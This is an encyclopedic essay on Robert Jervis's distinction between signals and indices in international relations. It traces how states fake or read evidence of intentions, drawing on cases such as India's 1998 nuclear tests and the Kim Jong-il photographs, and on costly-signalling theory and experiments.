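# Signals and indices: Robert Jervis on inferring intentions from behaviour that is hard to fake

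## Jervis's distinction between signals and indices

In 1970, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1940–2021) divided the evidence that states have about one another into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or action that sender and receiver both understand as an attempt to convey a message, such as a diplomatic note or a promise. An index is a statement or action that an observer takes as evidence because they believe it is tied to the actor's real capabilities or intentions. An ambassador who assures a foreign minister that his country wants peace is sending a signal. If he says the same to a colleague in a room with a hidden microphone, the remark is an index for whoever is listening, provided the listener thinks the ambassador doesn't know about the microphone.

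Jervis wanted to know why messages between rivals carry any information. A government that means to keep the peace will say so, but a government planning an attack has every reason to say the same. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager 2016) describes several incentives to mislead. An aggressor hides its plans so that the victim has no time to prepare. A leader who would back down rather than fight still prefers not to back down, so she overstates her resolve. Even allies mislead each other. A state willing to defend a partner may hide this, because a partner sure of support might provoke a war. Trager quotes Machiavelli's warning to an inexperienced diplomat that he could depend only on "surmises aided by your own judgment."

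Some theorists conclude that diplomatic talk is close to worthless. Wong (2016), in *Emotions and the Communication of Intentions in Face-to-face Diplomacy*, describes two such schools. Structural realists, who explain what states do by their relative power and the absence of a world government, hold that nobody can observe intentions, so prudent states look at power instead. One of them, John Mearsheimer, adds that diplomats seldom lie to each other, because no one would be trusting enough to believe the lie. Rational-choice theorists treat private conversation as cheap talk, meaning a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender, whether true or false.

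The historical record fits badly with either view. Trager found in earlier work that about half of the inferences in British foreign-policy documents between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters. Some of those inferences were surely wrong, but the officials who drew them were experienced and had a great deal at stake, and they plainly thought they were learning something from talk.

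### Where the idea came from

Jervis encountered the problem as a student. In *How I Got Here*, Jervis (2020) recalls finding Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* on the new-books display of the Oberlin College library. Schelling, an economist, analysed bargaining as strategic interaction, in which each side acts on a guess about how the other will respond and knows that the other is guessing too. This makes messages suspect, because a receiver who knows that the sender chose the words for their effect will discount them, and the sender will have allowed for the discount.

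Jervis's other main source was the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people manage the impressions they make. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), Goffman separated the expression a person gives, mostly in words, from the expression a person "gives off", which others treat as symptomatic of the person. In one of his examples, a crofter's wife in the Shetland Islands serves a local dish to a visitor from the mainland. When the visitor says he likes it, she checks the compliment by watching how fast he lifts his fork. Jervis applied Goffman's distinction to governments.

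Schelling brought Jervis to Harvard in 1966 after receiving his draft dissertation on signalling, which had arrived unexpectedly, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024). Jervis finished the book during two years there, took his doctorate from Berkeley in 1968, and published *The Logic of Images in International Relations* with Princeton University Press in 1970. Columbia University Press reissued it with a new preface in 1989. Jervis later thought that "signaling and deception" would have been a much better title, and described the work as combining rational choice and constructivism before either label was current. The book fitted no category in the field at the time, but it interested Michael Spence, one of Schelling's doctoral students in economics, who later won a Nobel Prize for his own theory of signalling.

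In *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, an image is what an observer believes about an actor that bears on how the actor will behave, such as that it keeps its promises or will back down under pressure. Scholars had written at length about military and economic power. Jervis studied how a state can influence the inferences that others draw about it, and noted that the image a state wants to project may be accurate or inaccurate. A sincere sender, which has the intention it displays, therefore faces much the same task as a pretender, which imitates the display without having the intention. Both are trying to convince an observer, and the sincere sender has no language that a pretender can't also use.

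### How signals work

The meaning of a signal rests, in Jervis's words, on "tacit or explicit understandings among the actors". Diplomatic language is full of these. Harold Nicolson, a British diplomat, wrote in his handbook *Diplomacy* (1939) that a government that says it "cannot remain indifferent" to a dispute is telling other governments that it will intervene. The phrase works as a threat because foreign ministries have used it that way for generations. Someone outside the profession, taking the words literally, could easily read it as mild concern.

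Actions can also work by convention, as in Jervis's example of the dispersal of American bombers. In a crisis, the United States might spread its bombers over many airfields to tell the Soviet Union that it took the matter seriously. Raising a certain flag over a certain building would send the same message if both governments had agreed beforehand that it meant "we regard this as grave".

Unlike a flag, dispersal also makes the bombers harder to destroy on the ground. A Soviet analyst might reason that a government which goes to this trouble thinks it may soon need the planes. This separate inference does not depend on any shared code, and the analyst could draw it even if Washington had hoped to keep the operation quiet. The same action can therefore be a signal in one respect and an index in another, so it helps to ask which of the two an observer is relying on when interpreting any behaviour.

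The example also shows how a signal can be misread. Officials in Washington know why they ordered the dispersal, so its meaning looks obvious to them. Officials in Moscow might read the same reports as evidence of an exercise, or of preparation for a first strike, since a state about to attack would want its remaining bombers safe from retaliation. In a later article on deterrence, Jervis argued more generally that a policy has its intended effect only if the other side perceives it as intended, and that statesmen seldom grasp how the other side sees things. An agreed flag would leave less room for this error, but it would mean nothing to a government that was not party to the agreement.

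A state can understand a signal without believing it, because both sides know that a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest actor can. Jervis compared signals to promissory notes, whose value depends on whether people expect the issuer to pay. A state has reason to honour its signals because it will want to send more. A government that uses a solemn assurance to cover an attack gains by it once, but its later assurances are less credible, even when they are sincere. This kind of reputation also supports formal commitments. Trager reports that scholars often trace the credibility of alliances to the damage that a state's reputation would suffer if it backed out, and that they expect more damage when the commitment is explicit and in writing.

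Signals should therefore carry the most weight between actors who expect to keep dealing with each other, and the least when one of them sees a single gain large enough to justify ruining its reputation. The French diplomat François de Callières advised in 1716 that a ruler should make a threat just before he strikes, so that the victim has no time to find allies. Until then, the ruler's ordinary courtesies would sound the same as usual. Someone who plans to deceive also needs a good reputation, and may have spent years building one.

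Wong finds this sort of explanation incomplete. He notes that in the formal models where private diplomacy can be credible, the parties are already disinclined to misrepresent themselves and their opponents know it, so nobody learns anything from the meeting itself. That seems right as a description of signals. If negotiators do learn something in person that they could not have learned from a telegram, they learn it from indices.

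### How indices work

Jervis wrote that indices carry "some inherent evidence" that an image is correct, because observers believe them to be "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions". An observer who relies on an index holds a theory, often unstated, that connects the behaviour with what the actor will do later. The observer also believes that the actor did not produce the behaviour to create an impression, either because it could not or because it did not think of doing so.

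A little probability makes the structure clearer, though the notation is a later convenience and Jervis did not argue this way. Suppose an observer is trying to tell a sincere sender from a pretender and sees some behaviour B. By Bayes' rule,

odds of sincerity after B = odds before B × P(B | sincere) / P(B | pretender).

If a pretender is just as likely as a sincere sender to show B, as with a bare assurance, the fraction equals one and the odds do not change. If the observer thinks B is four times as likely from a sincere sender as from a pretender, even odds of sincerity become four to one, or a probability of 80 per cent. The observer's theory determines how likely a sincere sender is to show B, and the belief about manipulation mostly determines how likely a pretender is to show it. Both probabilities are the observer's estimates, and either can be badly wrong.

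Jervis's standard examples differ in whether it is less certain that an index predicts behaviour or that it is hard to manipulate. With regime type, an observer may hold that dictatorships break treaties, or that democracies rarely fight each other, and so treat a country's constitution as evidence about its future conduct. Hardly any government would change its constitution to improve its bargaining position, so manipulation is a small worry. The theory linking regime type to conduct is more open to dispute. A Marxist who expects capitalist states to go to war over markets will not be reassured by a parliament and free elections.

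Past conduct is perhaps the index people use most readily. They reason that a state that kept its word in the last three crises will probably keep it in the next one, because its behaviour reveals a stable character. But circumstances may explain the record better than character does, and the people in charge may have changed. A government may also behave well because it knows others are watching its record, which would make that record partly a display. In Jervis's scheme, past conduct also gives a state's signals their value.

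Observers trust overheard private talk on the simple and rather plausible theory that people say what they think when there is nobody to impress. This inference depends on whether the speakers really thought nobody else was listening. Observers trust a diplomat's drunken remarks on the folk-psychological theory that alcohol loosens people's control over what they say. Even if that theory is right, an observer may still misjudge the government's intentions, because a candid diplomat reveals only what he believes, and his government may not have told him its plans.

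Wong adds his own subject, emotion in face-to-face negotiation, to the list, and here he makes the theory explicit. According to the appraisal theory of emotions in psychology, an emotion reflects how a person judges a situation. Wong argues that an observer can therefore infer the judgement from the emotion. Anger, for example, suggests dissatisfaction and blame. In the experiments he draws on, anger conveys resolve, but persistent anger lowers trust between the parties.

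Wong opens with an episode from US–Syrian negotiations in 1991, taken from the memoirs of James Baker, then Secretary of State. A Syrian minister leaned over to President Hafez Assad and warned him in Arabic that Baker was really angry. Assad seemed puzzled and asked why, since they were negotiating. Then he and Baker made eye contact, and Assad seemed to sense that he had reached a limit. This is Baker's account, so he inferred what Assad sensed from Assad's face. Wong offers such cases as a plausibility probe, not as proof.

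Wong considers an objection from constructivist scholars to reading emotions this way, which is that the meaning of an emotional display depends on shared customs. If so, some displays of anger would be signals in Jervis's terms. For example, if everyone at the table knows that people usually refuse a first offer by raising their voice, a raised voice is a conventional refusal and is little evidence of anyone's state of mind. Wong answers that the emotions and their basic meanings are universal, but the rules for showing them vary. An observer therefore needs to know the local rules before treating a display as an index.

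### What the distinction is not

People often remember the distinction as one between words and deeds. Jervis's own examples rule that out.

| | Signal | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A note that a government "cannot remain indifferent" | A drunken remark; an overheard conversation |
| Deeds | Raising an agreed flag; dispersing bombers as a warning | A record of keeping or breaking treaties |

In *Robert Jervis*, a profile from 2000, Jervis's Columbia colleague Jack Snyder writes that signals and indices are "now commonly referred to as 'cheap talk' and 'costly signals.'" The two pairs of terms overlap but do not match. Bomber dispersal uses fuel and crews but is still a signal, while a diplomat who talks too freely after dinner supplies an index at no expense to himself. In a fuller passage of the profile, Snyder calls indices too costly "or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up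 to fake", and the part about make-up comes closer to what Jervis had in mind.

Even that wording defines an index as something nobody can actually fake. Trager goes further in the same direction when he contrasts signals, which a state can manipulate, with indices "such as a state's population or resources", which it cannot. Population is hard to alter, but Jervis's definition requires only that the observer believe the behaviour cannot be manipulated, and a government can publish a false census. The difference matters in a book about deception because, if indices were by definition impossible to fake, an intelligence service that trusted a planted document would not have been relying on an index, and there would be no way to describe its mistake.

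Because the definition depends on what the observer believes, behaviour can stop being an index without changing. A listener may learn a great deal from a microphone hidden in an ambassador's office. Once he suspects that the ambassador has found it, the conversations he records are no longer indices for him, even if they are as candid as before. If the ambassador has found it but the listener suspects nothing, the conversations are still indices for him.

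## How indices are faked and how observers respond

An ambassador who finds a microphone in his office can remove it, but then the other government knows he has found it. He can also leave it in place and hold conversations he wants the other side to hear, which is one of Jervis's cases of a manipulated index. The listener relies on overheard talk to learn what the ambassador thinks, so the ambassador stages talk that sounds private but doesn't reflect his thoughts. The listener then either believes him or notices something wrong and stops trusting the microphone.

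Jervis's other cases follow the same order. A negotiator who knows that his counterparts treat anger as a sign that he has reached his limit can lose his temper on purpose, well short of the limit. An intelligence service can give its agents false information before sending them somewhere the enemy is likely to capture them. These agents don't have to pretend, because they believe what they confess after holding out as long as they can. The interrogators may be right about how prisoners behave and still be deceived, because the prisoners were misinformed before their capture.

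Faking an index works only if the actor knows what the observer is watching and roughly why. For example, feigning rage achieves little if the observer thinks shouting is the customary way to refuse a first offer.

### What faking does to the odds

A hypothetical example shows how much an observer can learn from an index that few pretenders display. Suppose that 50 of 100 actors are sincere and 50 are pretenders, so an observer starts out 50 per cent confident that any one of them is sincere. If 80 per cent of sincere actors and 10 per cent of pretenders display the index, then 40 sincere actors and 5 pretenders display it. An observer who sees it should therefore be about 89 per cent confident that the actor is sincere (40 out of 45).

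Now suppose the pretenders find out what the observer is looking for, and 60 per cent of them learn to show it. The index now comes from 40 sincere actors and 30 pretenders, so the probability that an actor showing it is sincere is 57 per cent. An observer who hasn't heard about the change still puts it at 89 per cent, because he is calculating correctly from an outdated figure for how many pretenders show the index.

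The same figures show why a trusted index is the most rewarding kind to fake. Before pretenders learned to fake it, 10 sincere actors and 45 pretenders failed to show the index, so an observer who did not see it put the chance that the actor was sincere at 18 per cent. A pretender who fakes the index in front of an unsuspecting observer raises that estimate to 89 per cent. Faking a weak index, which 50 per cent of sincere actors and 40 per cent of pretenders show, raises the estimate only from about 45 to 56 per cent, so there is little reason to fake it.

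Once the observer allows for faking, it benefits the faker less. The observer's belief is now 57 per cent when an actor shows the index and 33 per cent when the actor does not. Sincere actors also lose, because the observer believes them much less even though they behave exactly as before.

### India's nuclear tests of 1998

A government that wants to explode a nuclear device underground has to dig shafts and bring in heavy equipment, and both are visible from above. American officials therefore had good reason to watch Pokhran, India's nuclear test range in Rajasthan. In late 1995, according to documents that Burr (2013) edited for the National Security Archive, US intelligence agencies detected signs of test preparations there. They were less sure whether the prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, had approved a test. The US government protested anyway, no test followed, and many observers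 gave the protest some of the credit.

According to Clark (2021), the protest also gave the Indian government "an excellent understanding of the keys" by which American imagery analysts recognised test preparations. When India prepared again in 1998, its teams avoided all of them. They worked at night, returned heavy equipment to its old parking place by dawn, and hid the evidence of shafts under camouflage netting.

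The planners also kept the decision from senior cabinet ministers. This resembles Jervis's case of the captured agents, because a minister who had never heard of the tests could have sincerely denied them to an American visitor.

India faked an index by making its test range look idle, which analysts took as evidence that no test was coming. Diamond (1998) reported in *India able to evade satellites* that recent pictures had shown nothing unusual, so none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert late on Sunday 10 May, when the first clear indications of a test emerged. India carried out three tests the next day.

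Parry (1998) points out in *India, the CIA & the Bomb* that India's new Hindu nationalist ruling party had publicly declared its intention to go nuclear, and that CIA analysts apparently reassured one another that it wasn't serious. It is usually sensible to discount a party's promises, since any party can make them, but this one was a true signal that contradicted a false index.

Concealment probably doesn't explain the whole failure. Diamond also describes a failure to heed clear warnings, and quotes John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that analysts "don't always look at every picture that's taken". People who had believed the ruling party's statements might have looked more closely at a quiet range.

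After India's nuclear tests, CIA director George Tenet conceded: "We did not get it right. Period." (*Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, 1998). Phyllis Oakley, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, told a reporter that "we were all wrong", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*.

Trust in the index also fell. The Senate was then considering a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and a newspaper report, *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998), quoted a Senate aide who asked what the failure implied about whether satellites could verify compliance. If a quiet test range is no longer strong evidence that no test is planned, a government with no plans to test loses one way to show it.

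### Becoming the image

India could make a test range look idle for a few months and still carry out its tests. Other displays can't be faked this way, because an actor can produce them only by becoming what it displays. A state that abolishes its army to look harmless has no army to attack with, whatever its motives were. A state that starts a major war to convince others it will run terrible risks actually runs those risks by doing so. Snyder's phrase about an actor's make-up fits these cases better than it fits a drunken remark or a burst of anger.

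Whether this protects the observer depends on what he fears and how far ahead he is looking. If a neighbour is afraid of invasion next year, the abolition of the army is enough to reassure him, whether the government is pacifist or merely cunning. If he is afraid of invasion in ten years, he has to ask how fast the state could rearm. If rearming would take five years, and he would notice within one and need two more to prepare, he is safe even if the government is only pretending to be peaceful. But if the state has kept its reservists trained and its weapons in storage, and could be ready in two months, he depends on its intentions again, and he can infer little about those from the abolition.

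A state can't take back a major war, but observers may disagree about what it shows. Jervis argued in *Deterrence and Perception* that a state with a reputation for low resolve can change it only by running an obviously high risk or fighting a costly conflict, because people discount statements and symbolic gestures that contradict what they already think. He called this plausible but said it still lacked empirical evidence. He gave the example of the United States, which fought for years in Vietnam, a country of little intrinsic value to it, and then lost. Jervis left open whether other governments were more impressed by the fighting or by the defeat.

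Because of that ambiguity, an actor can also leave its behaviour unchanged and argue about what it means. Jervis called this "coupling" and "decoupling" an index. In an essay for the *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (organised by Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg, 2022), Stacie Goddard and Ronald Krebs mention that the Carter administration deliberately presented an invasion of Zaire's Shaba province as an African problem, not an East–West one. If others accepted that description, an American decision to stay out would be poor evidence of what the United States would do in a confrontation with the Soviet Union. Goddard and Krebs also note that some meanings are so widely taken for granted that talk won't easily change them.

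### The photographs of Kim Jong-il

A signal can also supply an index that counts against the sender. In mid-August 2008 the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-il, disappeared from public view. American and South Korean officials said that he had probably had a stroke, which North Korea denied. On 11 October state media released undated photographs of him inspecting a military unit. The photographs were signals, since everyone understood that they were meant to show that Kim was well. But *Photos of Kim meet with skepticism* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2008) reported that the setting closely resembled that of pictures from August, and that the greenery behind him looked more like summer than autumn. The greenery was an index because North Korea probably hadn't considered what it would reveal.

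Each later batch of photographs seemed to answer doubts about the previous one, as a report in the Norwegian publication Ny Tid describes. In early November, two photographs showed Kim at a football match, this time with autumn colours. Experts noted that his smile was symmetrical, which counted against serious facial paralysis, but also that his left hand lay limply in his lap or stayed in a pocket, and that he wasn't wearing his usual platform shoes. A few days later North Korea released 14 photographs in which he walked about and clapped. The analysts were explaining their indices to the press, so North Korea could learn from the newspapers what to fix. North Korea still didn't say when the pictures were taken, and according to the Wilson Center's *Monthly Recap* for November, nobody had determined their date or whether they were authentic.

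Ryoo Kihl-jae, a professor at the University of North Korean Studies in Seoul, treated the whole campaign as an index. He told the press that the North's great efforts to show that Kim was fine were themselves a sign that he wasn't. This inference is sound if a government is more likely to mount such a campaign when its leader is ailing than when he is healthy. If it is three times as likely, an observer who thought there was an even chance that the leader was healthy should lower that estimate to one in four.

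But the campaign had other possible explanations. Ryoo himself described Kim as very sensitive to how outsiders saw him, and a healthy but touchy leader might also have answered the rumours. Other analysts connected the timing with Barack Obama's election. This kind of reasoning can also be inconsistent. If photographs make an observer think good health is less likely, their absence must make him think it more likely, because his starting belief is an average of the beliefs he would hold in each case. An observer who would take either photographs or their absence as a sign of illness learns nothing from either.

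Ryoo was right that something was wrong. In CBS News' *Kim Jong Il's doctor opens up on '08 stroke* (2011), the French neurosurgeon François-Xavier Roux confirmed he had found Kim in a coma in Pyongyang in August 2008. He also said Kim was conscious and speaking before Roux went home in September.

### The observer's defences

The best protection against a faked index seems to be watching something the actor doesn't know about. The observer has to act on a secret index to benefit from it, but doing so may reveal it, as Washington did in 1995 when it protested India's preparations for nuclear tests. Revealing it may have been reasonable if the protest really did delay the tests by more than two years. The observer also can't be sure the index is still secret, because an ambassador who has found a hidden microphone and acts well sounds much like one who hasn't found it.

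Observers can also look for several independent indices. With the original figures, 80 per cent of sincere actors and 10 per cent of pretenders show each index, so an observer who sees two should be 98 per cent confident that the actor is sincere. This assumes that a pretender who shows one is no more likely to show the other. If pretenders stage both together 60 per cent of the time, the observer should be at most 52 per cent confident. That is lower than for a single faked index, because only 64 per cent of sincere actors happen to show both.

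Egypt carried out a deception of this kind before the October War of 1973. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* describes a plan that hid the training and the build-up of equipment, and sent Israel a great deal of direct and indirect information suggesting that the Arab states lacked the means or the will to fight, or that the international climate was unfavourable. Much of the evidence that seemed to come from separate sources therefore came from the same Egyptian plan.

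Yet Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) argues that Israel also had enough genuine indicators to give warning. It largely blames the failure to warn on a preconception in Israeli intelligence, known as "the concept", that the Arab states would not start a war. More indices don't help much if the observer has already decided what they must mean.

Another defence is to trust only behaviour that takes substantial resources to stage. This discourages pretenders who have little to gain, but not those who expect to gain more from the deception than they spend on it, and it may exclude a sincere actor who lacks the resources. Observers can also misjudge how much a deception requires. The measures Clark describes at Pokhran took patience and discipline, but they cost little compared with a nuclear test programme.

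An observer who has been fooled may stop believing things, which leads to other errors. In the earlier case, 80 per cent of sincere actors and 10 per cent of pretenders show the index. If the observer wrongly assumes that pretenders show it as often as sincere actors, his estimate of the chance that an actor is sincere stays at 50 per cent after he sees the index, when it should rise to 89. A sincere actor then cannot use that index to convince him.

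The BBC and the *Times* of London pointed to apparent inconsistencies in a photograph of Kim Jong-il standing among soldiers, including a mismatched shadow and odd pixels around his legs. In Scientific American's *Did North Korea fake photos of Kim Jong-il?*, Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, explained both. The sun was so low that a curve of a few inches in the surface behind the men would account for the shadow. The pixels were a side effect of image compression, and Farid found the same pattern around everyone else's feet. The BBC had noticed something that a doctored picture might contain, but apparently hadn't checked how often genuine pictures contain it too.

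Farid said he could find no traces of tampering in the photograph, but he would not call it authentic. Even a genuine picture would have proved little about Kim's health. In RNZ's *Doctor confirms North Korean leader's stroke*, Roux said that newly published official photographs seemed recent and authentic and that Kim still appeared to be in charge. The sceptics were right that Kim had had a stroke, though those who thought the pictures were fake were probably wrong.

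## Costly signals and how observers read behaviour in practice

A costly signal is a message made believable by a loss that the sender accepts now or would suffer for breaking its word. It helps an observer judge sincerity only if the loss would deter a pretender but not a sincere sender. An observer who trusts only costly behaviour, as a defence against faked indices, therefore still has to ask for whom it is costly.

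Suppose two governments promise not to attack a neighbour, but only one is sincere. Each gains 10 if the neighbour believes it, and either can back its promise by pulling its troops away from the border. The sincere government loses 4 by withdrawing, because it has little use for troops there. The insincere one would lose 12, because it would have to bring them back in full view before attacking. Withdrawing therefore leaves the sincere government 6 ahead but would leave the other 2 behind, so only the sincere government withdraws and the neighbour can tell them apart.

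If B is what a sender gains from being believed and C is what the signal costs it, separation requires

C(sincere) < B(sincere) and C(pretender) > B(pretender).

The neighbour learns from a withdrawal because it costs the two governments different amounts. If it cost both 4, both would withdraw, and if it cost both 12, neither would, so the neighbour would learn nothing in either case. Higher stakes can also make the signal unreliable. If a surprise attack made deception worth 15 to the pretender, it would withdraw despite the cost of 12 and gain 3.

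Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when schooling can signal an applicant's productivity to an employer who cannot observe it. In his model, some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2. A unit of schooling costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones one half, counting effort as well as money. Spence assumes that schooling does not make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

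A less productive applicant who went to school would be left with 2 − y, which is less than 1 if y is above 1. A more productive applicant would be left with 2 − y/2, which is more than 1 if y is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's later experience with new hires confirms the rule.

Separation can still leave all the applicants worse off. If half are in each group, an employer who ignored schooling would pay everyone the average, 1.5. If the employer requires 1.5 units of schooling, the less productive get 1 and the more productive get 2 minus the 0.75 that schooling costs them, or 1.25.

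Spence credits Jervis with the terms "signal" and "index" but uses them differently. For Spence, an index is an observable attribute that a person cannot alter, such as race or age, and a signal is one that the person can alter. An applicant who takes a degree out of love for the subject therefore sends a signal without trying to communicate. Jervis would have called that degree an index, provided the employer believed that motive. Spence would call a negotiator's anger a signal, since the negotiator can fake it, even when the other side takes it as an index in Jervis's sense.

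Spence also explains that his applicants need costly signals because they look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. The cost makes their signals credible, as reputation does for governments.

### Four kinds of cost

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can make a commitment costly. She can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. She can also tie her hands by making a public threat, because voters will punish her if she backs down. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to a book on tying hands, traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s.

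A sender incurs sunk costs when it signals, whatever it does later, and tied-hands costs only later, if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that the timing of a cost and its dependence on later behaviour can combine in four ways, and named the remaining two.

| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
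| The sender pays now | Sunk cost: building a military base abroad | Reducible cost: evacuating civilians before a possible war |
| The sender pays later | Instalment cost: running the base every year | Tied-hands cost: losing votes after backing down from a public threat |

Instalment costs can be large. Quek puts the total cost of equipping existing airbases to hold American nuclear weapons at $384 million, and estimates that maintaining one such base in a NATO country costs about $260 million a year. But a sender may stop paying instalments, so an observer has reason to discount these costs.

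A reducible cost is one that the sender incurs up front but can offset by keeping its word. Evacuating families from a border town is expensive and disruptive, but it saves lives if war comes. This makes fighting slightly less costly for the government that ordered the evacuation, so its threat to fight is more believable even if the evacuation does nothing to help win the war.

Quek uses this to explain something that puzzled Jervis in 1970. Several of President Kennedy's moves in the crises over Berlin and Cuba carried little cost or could have been bluffs, yet governments routinely rely on such moves. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, which would have reduced the cost of a war. Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. This was among the last important reports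 Khrushchev received before his letter of 26 October 1962 proposing a settlement. Quek classes the hospital order as a costly signal. In Jervis's terms, it was an index if Khrushchev believed that Washington had not issued it to influence him.

### Why reassurance costs benign senders too

A leader who intends to fight loses nothing by tying her hands, because she will never face the penalty for backing down. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, draws the general lesson that a credible signal must carry a penalty for a dishonest sender, but not necessarily for an honest one. Honest senders therefore have ways to look tough that require little sacrifice, but Yoder argues that looking harmless usually requires more.

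A state that cuts its army has less protection against its other enemies. An arms control agreement is convincing only if it favours the other side, since a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. Buying only defensive weapons is most reassuring when offensive ones would have been more efficient, which means a peaceful state gets less security for its money. Even contributing to international institutions costs a benign state money it could have saved by letting a richer country pay.

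In the example of the two governments, suppose that withdrawing from the border would expose the sincere one to attack by a third country, raising its cost from 4 to 11. It would keep its troops in place, although it had no plans to use them, and the neighbour would see the same behaviour from both governments.

Public promises are a weaker remedy here than in a crisis. Hawkish voters seldom punish a leader for going back on a concession to a rival, and Yoder cites experiments in which assurances created smaller audience costs than threats, or none. A rising state has a further problem, because even a hostile one would cooperate until it had the power to do otherwise. According to Yoder, this is why American observers could infer so little about China's later behaviour from its cooperation in the early 2000s.

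Yoder does not rule out reassurance, but a signal can cost a sincere sender almost as much as it costs a pretender, and the sincere sender may decide that being believed isn't worth that cost.

### Are indices simply costly signals?

Snyder was partly right to equate indices with costly signals. A government planning an invasion needs its army, so the separating condition explains why a neighbour trusts a government that abolishes its own. But it doesn't explain why someone listening through a hidden microphone trusts an ambassador who doesn't know it is there. It would be a stretch to call the ambassador's ignorance a cost, since he has never considered lying to the listener and so nothing is deterring him from it.

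The political scientist Jonathan Mercer, a former student of Jervis, holds that cost does not distinguish signals from indices. Yet he also calls behaviour an index when it is too costly to be a signal. These statements are compatible if high cost is only one of several reasons to think that an actor was not trying to influence observers.

Jervis raised a different objection, that observers disagree about what is costly. An American official might expect a large defence budget to impress Moscow because taxpayers give up so much to pay for it. Jervis pointed out that Stalin could see it differently, since on a Marxist view arms spending keeps capitalist economies from falling into depression. If so, the budget was no sacrifice, and a government with no will to fight had the same reason to spend the money. In his article on deterrence, Jervis similarly noted that one side may see as a reward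 what the other intends as a punishment.

Observers can also agree on how costly an action was and disagree about what it reveals. During the Vietnam War, some American officials thought the United States should behave like a "good doctor", who does everything he can for a patient even if the patient dies. According to this theory, allies who saw how much the United States had sacrificed for South Vietnam would trust it more, whether or not it won. But an ally could just as well conclude that a country that had suffered so much for so little would stay out of the next war.

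A real misreading of this kind occurred in October 1973, during the war between Israel and the Arab states. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) recounts how the Nixon administration put American forces around the world on high alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. The alert puzzled Soviet leaders. Many concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from Watergate, and others underestimated how serious the alert was.

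The separating condition seems right, but an observer can apply it only by estimating what a pretender would have lost and gained by behaving the same way. The sender's estimates may be quite different.

### What observers respond to

Quek removed this difficulty in an experiment by telling people what a signal cost. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant was told about only one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly". Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

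| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Threats that cost 10 were more believable than free ones, except with instalments, where the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). A cost of 2 helped only when it was reducible. For the other three kinds of cost, average believability fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Quek sees this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve.

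The ratings at cost 0 are harder to explain. These threats differed only in wording, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap of 1.34 is bigger than the effect of raising a sunk cost from 0 to 10, which was 0.85. Participants apparently responded to the description of the cost as well as to its size, even though the dispute was imaginary and they had been told the exact cost.

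Officials have to work out the costs of a signal for themselves, if they think about them at all. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to find out what evidence officials used to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. She studied British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

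Costly-signal theory predicts that these observers would rely on actions such as withdrawing from a foreign intervention or joining a binding international organisation, while another theory predicts that they would look mainly at changes in the adversary's armed forces. Yarhi-Milo found that the cases fitted better with what she calls selective attention. Political leaders attend to evidence that fits their own theories and expectations, and to vivid impressions such as those from personal meetings. Intelligence agencies concentrate on weapons and forces, which they have the staff to count and are used to counting.

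This account builds on Jervis's remark that observers interpret even costly behaviour differently "because some of them saw a certain correlation while others either saw none". Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest in an adversary's country. An official who believes that governments start wars to distract their people will treat the unrest as an index of coming aggression, and one the adversary is unlikely to have arranged. A colleague who rejects the theory will not treat it as evidence of aggression. Similarly, an official who already distrusts the adversary can attribute a costly concession to economic trouble or a wish to deceive, and keep the same opinion.

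Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the officials were right about their adversaries, so her findings can't show that a leader's impression from a meeting is better evidence than a count of missiles. They do show that a sender who wants to influence leaders should not rely on missiles alone.

Katagiri and Min tried to measure statistically the influence of different kinds of evidence. They digitised more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–1963 and used them to track, week by week, what the Soviet Union and East Germany said in public and in private, and how resolved the White House thought the Soviets were. Under the usual theory, public statements should count for at least as much as actions, because they make it harder for a leader to back down, and private statements should count for least.

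Katagiri and Min found a different order, in which actions influenced White House assessments far more than statements did, and private statements influenced them more than public ones. They argue that private messages had more influence than public ones because they were clearer. An American service that monitored foreign broadcasts and press recorded over 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin alone, many of them aimed at other audiences. By contrast, the National Security Council explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin in only 13 of its 172 meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death.

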